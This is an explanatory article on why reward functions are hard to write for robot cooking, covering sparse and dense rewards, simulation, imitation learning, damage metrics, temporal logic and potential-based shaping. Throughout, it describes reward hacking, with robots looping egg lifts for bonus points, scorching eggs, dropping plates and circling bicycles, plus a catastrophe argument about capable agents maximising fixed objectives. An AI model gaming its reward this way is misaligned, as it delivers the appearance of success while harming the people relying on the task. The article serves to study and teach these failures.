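# Why reward functions are hard to write for real-world tasks such as cooking, and what simulation can and cannot supply

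## What does a robot need in order to learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score for what it does. A learning algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely in future, so the program improves without being shown the right moves. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, robots that walk over rough ground, drones that beat human racing champions and language models that solve mathematics problems. Somebody has to supply a way to score an attempt and a place where the learner can make a very large number of attempts, and both are hard to provide for cooking.

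For example, a robot arm at a counter might have to fry an egg and put it on a plate. It has a stove, a pan, some oil and a spatula.

### States, actions and the return

The *state* is the condition of the kitchen at a given moment, including where the arm and the objects are, how hot the pan is and how far the egg white has set. The robot has no direct access to most of this, so it relies on *observations*, such as camera images, the angles of its joints and perhaps the force at its wrist. It uses these to choose an *action*, usually a small motor command, many times a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current robots the policy is usually a neural network, and the robot learns by adjusting the numbers inside it. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which starts with a raw egg and ends when the egg is plated or the attempt fails.

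A single camera image leaves out a lot, such as the temperature of the pan, so a policy often works from a series of recent observations and actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot learning in simulation, explains that ideally the robot keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. In practice, according to the survey, researchers often settle for a compact summary of the sensor signals.

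After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that a *reward function* computes from the state and the action. Learning tries to maximise the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. This sum is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Eggs and pans vary, and the policy may pick actions partly at random, so its return varies from run to run. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the quantity to maximise as the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes the policy might produce.

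With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, while with $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the end counts as much as one now. Designers usually pick a value close to 1, and the exact value matters for a slow task. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second and takes three minutes to fry the egg, for a total of 1,800 steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, a reward of 1 for the finished egg is worth about 0.17 at the start. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it is worth about 0.00000001, which gives the robot almost no incentive to begin.

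Most of what a cook does brings no immediate reward. Warming the oil, for example, doesn't produce a fried egg, but it leads to states from which one is likely. Reinforcement learning therefore estimates the *value* of a state, which is the return the robot can expect from that state onwards. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, a state with a low immediate reward can have a high value, and nearly all the algorithms estimate values in some form to distinguish useful preparatory steps from useless ones.

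### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the egg is 1 if a fried egg is on the plate at the end and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*. It specifies the result and leaves the method open, which is an advantage because the robot may find a better way to lift an egg than its designer would have.

At the start of training, the policy moves the arm more or less at random, and every episode ends with a return of 0. The learning algorithm compares returns, then raises the probability of actions that came before better ones and lowers the probability of the others. If every return is 0, even a thousand failures don't show which way to change the policy, and training makes no progress until an attempt succeeds by luck.

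A robot that moves at random and is rewarded only for success can take a long time to earn its first reward. Suppose frying an egg takes six steps in order (grasp the egg, crack it over the pan, leave it until it sets, get the spatula under it, lift it, lower it onto the plate), and random movement gets each one right one time in ten, which is a generous estimate. Then one episode in a million succeeds. At three minutes an episode, a robot working day and night would need nearly six years, on average, to see its first reward.

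A *dense reward* also scores progress along the way, for example by giving a little for moving the gripper towards the egg and a little more for holding the egg over the pan. Early attempts then earn different returns, which gives the algorithm a basis for improving the policy. However, the designer must decide in advance what counts as progress, and the policy may learn to collect the progress points without ever frying an egg. Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*.

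Another option is to keep the sparse reward and start the episode closer to the goal. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI coding agents improve the policies of real robots, did this for delicate jobs such as pushing a pin into a hole. Its reset routine puts the robot back at the start of the hardest phase, so that nearly all the practice goes into the part that fails. For the egg, that would mean starting many episodes with a cooked egg in the pan and the spatula in the gripper, and somebody would still have to cook those eggs.

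### What a simulator supplies

The main attraction of simulation is that thousands of simulated robots can practice at once, which makes six years of unsuccessful attempts less of an obstacle. A physics simulator stores a scene as numbers (shapes, masses, positions, velocities) and moves it forward in short time steps. In each step, it takes the motor command, calculates the forces from the motors, gravity and contact between objects, and uses them to calculate where everything will be a few milliseconds later. The training software then reads the new state, builds the observation, computes the reward and checks whether the episode is over.

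*CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, shows this sequence in a standard toy problem, a cart that has to balance a pole. One routine sets the cart's target velocity from the action. The simulator then runs the physics step, and a second routine reads the positions of the cart and pole and produces the observation, the reward and the decision to stop or continue. Shorter time steps generally make the physics more accurate but take more computing.

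All of this is arithmetic, and a graphics processor can do it for thousands of copies of a scene at once. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), 4,096 copies of a soccer robot learned to jump at the same time, with the simulation running at 120 steps a second. The paper puts the speedup over simulators that run on ordinary processors at 100 to 1,000 times. Part of the speedup comes from copying less data between processors. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) explains that in older set-ups, the main processor handled the physics and the rewards while the graphics processor trained the network, and copying data between the two took up much of the time. Keeping everything on the graphics processor cuts training on many tasks from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single chip. A million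 episodes would take one real robot six years, but 4,096 simulated kitchens could run them in about twelve hours, even if each kitchen ran no faster than a real one.

A simulation is also easy to restart, because the software just reloads the starting values. The simulator stores *privileged state*, which means exact facts, such as the position of every object and the force at every contact, that a real robot can only estimate. A program can therefore check whether the spatula is under the egg by comparing a few coordinates.

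Even when measurement is easy, someone still has to decide what to measure. In the lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi calls designing rewards and tasks a big challenge in its own right for training in simulation, and says it is relatively simple for walking but hard for handling objects with dexterity. A walking robot can earn reward for moving forward and staying upright, but handling an egg well has no equally short description.

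The other difficulty is that a simulator is only a model. Put a simulated and a real kitchen in the same state $x$ and give both robots the same action $u$. Liu, in notes on *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, writes what happens next as

$$x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e), \qquad x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t, u_t)$$

where $e$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as masses and friction. The mismatch between the two results is the *sim-to-real gap*. Sometimes the settings are wrong: the simulated pan is lighter than the real one, and better measurement fixes it. Sometimes the simulator leaves an effect out altogether, and then no choice of settings will bring it back. Liu lists fluids and soft contacts among the usual omissions, and an egg involves both.

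A policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can do well in both. Aljalbout and colleagues separate those differences from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between the returns that one policy earns in each. To build this tolerance, trainers often vary the simulator's physics and appearance during practice (*domain randomization*). But small errors can still ruin a skill. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real tabletop scenes, with nothing soft, wet or hot in them, and deliberately introduced errors. On several tasks, skills that worked perfectly in the correct simulation failed every time once the geometry was slightly wrong, with the objects 10% off in size or the table 2 cm too low.

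### Learning from demonstrations

*Imitation learning* does not need a reward. A person controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) while the system records the robot's observations and actions at each moment. A network then learns to produce the recorded action for each observation. To teach the robot to fry an egg, someone would fry a few hundred eggs by teleoperation. This suits cooking fairly well because the recordings reflect the person's sense of when an egg is done, so nobody has to write it down.

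Collecting demonstrations is slow, however. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations that 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording. Simulation can speed this up too. One NVIDIA project generated 780,000 simulated runs in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration, though according to the monograph such data has so far worked best on tasks where geometry determines the outcome.

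The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) argues that the quality of the demonstrations limits a policy learned by copying, and that improving on them requires a criterion for measuring performance. That criterion is a reward, so the need to define one returns. A small mistake can also carry the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it has nothing to copy.

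Sun and colleagues had an AI coding agent write control programs for eight tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer. The programs succeeded on 27% of new object layouts when the agent wrote them once without trying them out, and on 97% after rounds of practice and revision in simulation. Two neural-network policies that copied 100 successful runs per task reached 31% and 50%, but they differ from the programs in design as well as in practice, so the rise from 27% to 97% is better evidence of what practice adds. All of these figures come from simulation. On four real robots, the finished programs succeeded in 80% of 280 trials.

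### A programming exercise and a fried egg

Unlike cooking an egg, a programming exercise with a suite of tests suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly. A language model writes an answer, and a computer runs the tests and returns a score within seconds. Each new attempt starts fresh and needs only computing, and thousands can run at the same time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and lists other fields where it applies, including mathematics with a proof checker and games with a winner. The score is still imperfect, because a model can produce code that passes the tests but is wrong.

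In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It helps if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, if a check takes seconds, if many checks can run at once, if the results contain little noise, and if solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has so far solved most of the field's benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he adds that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular, so this is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, also sets requirements for the practice environment, which has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

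Frying an egg falls short on nearly all the requirements for learning by trial and error. A kitchen has no automatic signal for whether an attempt passed or failed, and two people may disagree about the same yolk. Each attempt takes minutes and occupies a whole stove. Before the next one, someone has to throw the old egg away, wipe the pan, let it cool and fetch another egg. If frying takes three minutes and this reset takes two, a robot that never stops makes 288 attempts a day.

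A physical task can suit trial and error if the robot can easily score each attempt and reset the scene. A robot that tries to pick up objects can detect for itself whether its gripper is holding anything, and it can reset the scene by dropping the object back into the bin. This has let robots practise grasping on a huge scale. *Physical AI* cites one early study with more than 800,000 attempts on up to 14 robots, and another in which a policy trained on 580,000 attempts grasped unfamiliar objects with 96% success.

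Where a success check and a way to reset the scene are not readily available, somebody has to build them. Before any learning could start, Xiao and colleagues had their coding agents write a reset routine and an automatic success check for each task, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures for the check. Even then, practising was harder in the real world than in simulation. Three coding agents worked on Push-T, a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the motion of the block varied from one trial to the next.

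For the egg, the reward and the place to practise also depend on each other. In simulation, the reward can use any quantity the simulator tracks, but if the simulator doesn't model egg white setting in a hot pan, the reward can't measure how done the egg is. On a real stove the egg does set, but the robot needs a sensor, a person or a learned model to judge how done it is.

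## Why is a well-cooked dish hard to write as a reward?

A reward function has to turn "well cooked" into a number, which is hard for four reasons. Quality comes in degrees and is partly a matter of taste. Some of what matters is inside the food, where the robot's sensors don't reach. People don't state most of what they want. The things they do ask for conflict, so the designer has to decide how much of one to trade for another.

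### Taste, hidden temperatures and unspoken wishes

A yolk gradually goes from liquid to chalky as it cooks, and people disagree about when to stop. Food scientists deal with this by training tasters. In *Performance and Egg Quality of Laying Hens*, a study of chicken feed, six trained panelists graded hard-boiled eggs from 1 to 5 on appearance, aroma, taste, and the textures of the white and the yolk. A reward function would have to combine those five scores into one number. Another feed study, *Former Foodstuff-Based Diets on the Quality and Sensory Properties of Eggs*, found that its judges differed on every property they scored, though their scores stayed consistent when they repeated the tasting. The paper attributes the differences to how each judge used the scale. Calibration could remove that kind of disagreement, but people would still disagree about whether a yolk should be runny.

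A dish's looks are easier to score than its taste, and a better-looking dish doesn't always taste better. *Learning Multimodal Attention for Manipulating Deformable Objects with Changing States* (2023) describes a robot that learned to scramble eggs from teleoperated demonstrations. People shown paired photographs of a human's eggs and the robot's told them apart 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The robot's eggs looked much better than eggs made by replaying recorded movements, but tasters gave similar marks to those eggs, the robot's and the human's. A reward computed from camera images would have captured the difference in looks but not the flavour. The paper names cooking to a particular person's taste as the next challenge.

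The inside of the food is also hard to observe. A camera above the pan shows the top of an egg but not a scorched underside or the temperature at the centre of the yolk, and a chicken breast can be brown outside and raw in the middle. Designers often use cooking time instead. *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2023) describes a hot dog-making robot that puts a sausage on the grill, waits 600 seconds and moves it to the bun. That time may suit one grill and one size of sausage, but if the sausage starts out frozen, the robot can follow the instructions exactly and receive its full reward even though the middle is still cold.

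"Fry me an egg" also means don't start a fire, don't break the plate and don't use up the whole box of eggs to get one right. Nobody mentions these things because any cook knows them. *Cook2LTL* (Mavrogiannis, Mavrogiannis and Aloimonos, 2023) points out that egg recipes don't even tell the reader to crack the eggs. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves, with later rewards discounted so that it hurries. The problems they expect include oil tracked over the furniture, wine bottles knocked over on the way past, and one dish split into several small ones because each earns its own reward.

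Even the wishes people do state conflict with each other. A hotter pan cooks the egg faster but is more likely to burn it, and less oil makes the egg lighter but causes it to stick. The usual solution is to score how well the dish meets each wish, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results, but the weights are easy to get wrong.

### An egg reward and how it breaks

Suppose a designer wants a set white, without too long a wait, and writes

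$$R = W - 0.1\,m$$

where $W$ is 1 if the white has set and 0 if it hasn't, and $m$ is the cooking time in minutes. A gentle egg that takes four minutes scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An egg scorched over full heat for ninety seconds scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the robot learns to scorch eggs.

The designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for burning. The scorched egg's score drops to 0.35, and the gently cooked egg scores highest until the robot finds that it can break the yolk, flip the egg and finish in two and a half minutes without burning anything. That scores 0.75. A penalty of 0.3 for a broken yolk lowers it to 0.45. Then the robot stops turning off the stove, because turning the knob takes six seconds, which lowers the score by 0.01, and no term in the reward depends on whether the stove is off.

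| Attempt | First reward | With burning penalty | With yolk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, 4 minutes, stove off | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scorched, 1.5 minutes | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Yolk broken and egg flipped, 2.5 minutes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Gentle, 3.9 minutes, stove left on | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The weights are also hard to set. A burning penalty of 0.5 and a time penalty of 0.1 per minute make a burnt meal exactly as bad as five extra minutes of waiting. That may be about right for an egg, but not for onions that need 45 minutes over a low flame. With these weights, properly browned onions (1 − 4.5 = −3.5) score lower than onions burnt in 20 minutes (1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5), and both score lower than not cooking at all (0).

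### What happens to a feature with no weight

A reward of this kind is a weighted sum of features of the outcome:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Leaving a feature out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Two outcomes that differ only in that feature earn equal rewards, so training does not favor the better one. If making the feature worse raises the rest of the reward by even 0.01, the worse outcome earns more. For example, if the reward leaves out whether the stove is off, a robot earns nothing for turning it off, even if it can detect that the stove is on.

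*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared, limited resources, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

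The harm from leaving an attribute out of the reward depends on how low that attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's loss can grow without limit when the missing attributes can fall far enough and extra gains elsewhere can't keep making up for it. In a kitchen, a neglected plate of food can do little worse than go cold, but a neglected stove can burn the house down. It is also a strong assumption that everything competes for the same resources. Leaving the fridge alone takes no time or effort, so a reward with no term for the fridge will usually do no harm. The more worrying omissions are those where carelessness saves the robot time or effort, and a kitchen has many of them.

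### Reading preferences from the state of a room

People can't list everything they want, but a robot might infer some of it from their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives, so the room already reflects what they care about. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy floor suggests that somebody has been avoiding it.

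The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for a certain number of steps, mostly choosing actions that serve her own unknown reward. It considers what she could have done in that time and looks for the reward weights that make the state in which the robot finds the room most probable. The robot then maximises a sum of this inferred reward and the one it was given.

The experiments compared the new method, in small grid worlds, with a robot that followed only its stated reward and two that also avoided side effects. One of these two was penalized for any change to the features of the room, the other for making situations impossible to reach again. When the stated reward covered only getting to a purple door, the robot that followed it alone walked through a vase, and the other three went around. In a room with apple trees and two apples already in a basket, the stated reward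 was zero, and only the new method led the robot to pick more apples. It was also the only method that solved a task where the robot had to use up a battery to keep a toy train running, because both penalties counted using up the battery as damage.

That last result matters for cooking because cooking consists almost entirely of irreversible changes. A robot that avoids such changes will never crack an egg, but half-empty egg boxes and shells in the bin are evidence that the people in the house want their eggs used.

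The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that ran past the vase, and it avoided the vase. A kitchen robot could have the same problem with mistakes that no person would make, since the state of the room only reflects the mistakes people had a chance to make and avoided.

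Shah and colleagues also gave the robot exact knowledge of how its world works and a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases, so a person still had to anticipate that vases might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and reproduced particular skills of simulated bodies from a single observed state, but a cluttered kitchen is much harder. The two rewards can also still conflict. The inferred reward tends to favour leaving things as they are, so it won't encourage the robot to clean a messy kitchen. A tidy counter is good evidence that people want to avoid fires and broken plates, but it provides little evidence of how firm they want the yolk.

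### Measuring damage that task success ignores

Instead of inferring what people want to keep intact, a designer can measure damage directly. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, do this in two existing simulators of household tasks. Every object they track, and the robot itself, starts with 100 points of health and loses some whenever it suffers too much force, heat or liquid. For force, the loss at each time step is

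$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a collision, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, as when a gripper squeezes something that can't move. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each, $E$ is the load it can bear, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast it breaks beyond that. A plate has an $E$ of 50 and a $\Lambda$ of 10, so a load of 55 removes half its health in one step and a load of 60 destroys it. Damage from heat and liquid works the same way, with a safe temperature range and a tolerated amount of contact with water.

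The researchers then tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They gave it no extra training for these tasks. It turned on the stove in 88% of attempts, but did so without damaging anything in only 8%. For opening a microwave door, the figures were 92% and 4%. Any damage counted as a failure, so the percentages depend on where the damage thresholds lie. But on a benchmark that recorded only task success, both skills would have looked nearly solved.

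In one of their training experiments, the reward omitted damage to a plate. The robot began with the plate held above a counter and earned more reward the closer the plate came to its target, with a large bonus for reaching it. It learned to drop the plate, because falling was the quickest way down. When the researchers subtracted twice the measured damage from the reward, the robot learned to set the plate down gently, and safe placements rose from almost none to more than 80%. The same kind of penalty raised the rate of safe success from 20% to 100% for a robot moving a cup of water near electronics. It helped less with putting a cereal box on a shelf crowded with glass bottles, where the rate rose from 13% to 33%.

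Damage scores can help train a policy even without a reward. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations from people who couldn't see the health scores, and another on a larger set from which they had removed every episode with noticeable damage. They then ran each policy for 20 trials on a real robot arm, half shelving and half pouring. The first policy completed 70% of its tasks and the second 75%, but the rate of unsafe behaviour, such as spilling water on a laptop, was 75% for the first and only 15% for the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials. However, both policies received the positions of the objects as numbers instead of finding them in an image.

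Someone had to choose every object's parameters by hand. In the published settings, a beer bottle starts to take damage at a load of 15, a wine bottle at 50 and a coffee cup at 150. The researchers call these values approximations and suggest that language models could fill them in.

Food is a harder case because cooking an egg takes heat that would ruin a laptop. The simulator also stores only one temperature per object, so it can't represent a firm white around a runny yolk. As a result, no threshold on the damage score could distinguish a good fried egg from an overcooked one.

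### Stating order and timing in logic

Recipes depend on order and timing. The oil has to be hot before the egg goes in, and the egg has to be left alone until the white sets. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't always express such requirements. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) prove this for some preferences about the order of subtasks. In one of their simulated kitchens, a robot carries apples and eggs to a sink and should never deliver the same kind of item twice in a row. The current state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, so this kind of reward can't encourage alternating. They add a separate reward for choosing the next subtask, and this reward also takes the previous subtask as an input.

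Even when an ordinary reward can express the order, it can be awkward to write. Qian and colleagues had a language model write ordinary and two-level rewards for a salad-making task with a preferred chopping order. Among the rewards that still got the salad made, 93% of the two-level ones produced the right order, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones.

*Temporal logic* is an older way to describe sequences. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including *eventually* (◇), *always* (□) and *until* (U). Part of the egg task might read

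$$\Diamond\,(\text{egg on plate}) \;\wedge\; (\text{spatula away}\ \,\mathcal{U}\ \,\text{white set}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,(\text{pan below } 180\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C})$$

The egg must eventually reach the plate, the spatula must not touch the egg until the white has set, and the pan must never get hotter than 180 degrees.

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) shows how to turn such a formula into a reward automatically. Each condition gets a margin, a number that is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. *Eventually* takes the largest margin over the episode, and *always* takes the smallest. *And* takes the smaller of its two parts' margins. Suppose the white has to reach 80 degrees at some point and the pan has to stay below 180. If the white reaches 84 and the pan peaks at 170, the margins are 4 and 10, so the reward is 4. If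 the pan peaks at 230, its margin is −50 and so is the reward, however well the white sets. In the weighted sum, by contrast, the time saved could make up for scorching the egg.

Li and colleagues tested this on a real robot putting a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. After about 800 practice attempts of six seconds each, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials. A conventional reward with three hand-tuned weights failed to teach it when to let go. The robot trained with the formula did quiver slightly as it moved, because the formula didn't limit how hard the joints could work.

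Taking the smallest margin doesn't entirely remove the need for weights either, because the margins have to be on comparable scales. If one is in degrees and another in metres, a margin of two centimetres counts as 0.02 and is nearly always the smallest, so the robot would practise little except its aim. Li and colleagues rescaled the margins by hand.

The logic also doesn't help determine whether a condition is true. A formula can require the egg white to set before the spatula moves in, but a sensor or program has to detect that it has set, and such detectors make errors. In the toaster experiment, a motion-tracking system with external cameras followed the robot's hand, and the task ended before any heat was involved. Mavrogiannis and colleagues use a language model to translate recipes into temporal logic and fill in steps that the recipe skips, but they tested the results only in a simulated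 kitchen.

People can read a specification written in formal logic and still miss its mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether a robot following a specification would always win a simple game of capture the flag. The participants had three answers to choose from and were right 45% of the time on average. They usually failed to notice when a specification allowed the robot to lose. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, and the participants familiar with formal methods tended to be overconfident.

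*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an algorithm can guarantee efficient learning from such formulas in every environment only when a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether the goal was met. No fixed number of steps can confirm "never start a fire", but cooking a single egg only requires a goal with a time limit, such as "don't start a fire in the next half hour".

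### Would a long enough list of terms do?

Finding the missing reward terms for a robot that fries eggs at one counter mostly takes work. Its arm has limited reach and its mistakes are visible, so the designer can watch it, add a term and train it again. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can typically fix the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a compatible conclusion from theory. In their model, a fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, but one that the person keeps revising can keep producing value. They compare an incomplete objective to a business contract, which can't cover every eventuality either.

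The argument that this problem exists in principle applies to much more capable machines. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A reward function built from a message of $k$ bits can't contain more than $k$ bits about the designer's preferences, and the more outcomes an agent can bring about, the more of them the reward has to rank correctly. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent of limited ability can be useful.

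The number of terms the reward needs therefore depends on what the robot can do. A few are enough for a robot that can only move a spatula, but the reward needs many more if the robot can also open drawers, order groceries and disable the smoke alarm, including some for things nobody has seen a robot do.

Adding terms to the reward doesn't help with the other difficulties. A term for yolk temperature is useless if the robot can't measure or estimate that temperature. A longer formula can describe one person's ideal egg more precisely, but somebody still has to find out what that person likes, and the next person may want something else.

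Every new term also needs a weight, and testing a set of weights means training with them. Li and colleagues considered an exhaustive search over their three weights infeasible on a physical robot. Multiplying all three by the same number changes nothing, so only two ratios matter. Trying five values of each ratio would take 25 training runs. If each run needed 800 attempts, as the toaster task did, the search would use 20,000 eggs and take about ten weeks at 288 eggs a day. With ten terms there are nine ratios, and the same search would take nearly two million training runs.

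## What happens when a robot optimises a hand-written reward?

Designers add some terms to a hand-written reward, such as the progress points of a dense reward, only to help an untrained robot get started. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. The learning algorithm adds these points to the points for what the diner wants, so the behaviour with the highest total may no longer accomplish the task.

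### Twenty lifts and no egg

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for putting an egg on the plate, which ends the episode, and 0.1 each time the robot lifts the egg towards the plate. A robot that lifts the egg once and serves it gets 1.1. If there is time for twenty lifts, a robot that keeps lifting the egg and lowering it back into the pan gets 2.0 without serving anything.

Serving on the twentieth lift would earn even more, 3.0, but the robot may never learn to do so. Once it has learned the loop, an attempt that happens to plate the egg on the third lift earns only 1.3, so the algorithm makes early serving less likely.

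Without a time limit, serving never pays. Say the robot acts ten times a second, each lift takes five seconds and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999. Lifting forever is then worth

$$0.1 + 0.1\,\gamma^{50} + 0.1\,\gamma^{100} + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma^{50}} \approx 2.05$$

compared with about 1.1 for serving now. The comparison comes out the same after every lift, so the best policy under this reward never fills the plate.

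A designer who notices this might raise the reward for serving to 10. That works until someone changes $\gamma$ to 0.9999, perhaps to suit slower dishes, which makes lifting forever worth about 20. Rewarding only the first lift removes the loop. But Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that even a one-time bonus can change which way of doing the task scores best. For example, the bonus could make using the spatula score higher than tipping the egg straight out of the pan.

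### Charging for lost progress

Klassen (2016) retells a real case of such a loop in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the robot moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, it receives an extra

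$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot gets a bonus for making progress and loses it if the progress is undone. For the egg, let the potential be 0.1 while the egg is in the air and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, each lift adds 0.1 to the reward and each lowering subtracts 0.1. Putting the egg on the plate also subtracts 0.1, cancelling the bonus from the preceding lift.

| Plan | 0.1 for every lift | Potential of 0.1 in the air |
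|---|---|---|
| Lift once and serve | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Lift and lower twenty times, never serve | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lift and lower nineteen times, then lift and serve | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With discounting, serving at once beats serving after nineteen pointless lifts, because the reward for the plate arrives sooner.

The method works for any potential because nearly everything cancels when the extra rewards are added up over an episode of $T$ steps:

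$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on anything the robot does. If the potential is also zero in every state where an episode can end, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't affect which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the ending matters because no later step subtracts the potential added on the last step. Without a zero potential at the end, the robot would be rewarded for having the egg in mid-air when time runs out.

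Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that an extra reward of any other form will leave the best policy unchanged.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the return the best policy would earn from there. Learning would then be easy, but a designer who knew those values would hardly need to train anything, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. For a recipe, the potential could similarly depend on how many steps the robot had completed.

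Potential-based shaping preserves what the original reward favours, including its mistakes. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for any egg on a plate, raw or burnt, shaping won't make it cook the egg properly. The guarantee covers only how policies compare, not how quickly training finds a good one, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning. The classical result also assumes a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* while reviewing methods that revise their guidance as the robot learns. The robot must be able to measure the potential, which is easier for an egg in the air than for a half-set egg white.

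### A flipped brick and an empty grasp

Wang and colleagues say that most designers in practice use plain bonuses for subgoals. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), training a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only stacked bricks, the arm never learned the full task. Adding a bonus for grasping taught it to grasp, but slowly. Another bonus for reaching the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned to stack only when the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its target.

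The researchers made several mistakes while writing the reward. In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Under the published reward, a brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that only a held brick can be that high. If the code tracks a point on the wrong part of the brick, turning the brick over can raise that point without lifting the brick. Other bonuses produced grips that were unsuitable for stacking.

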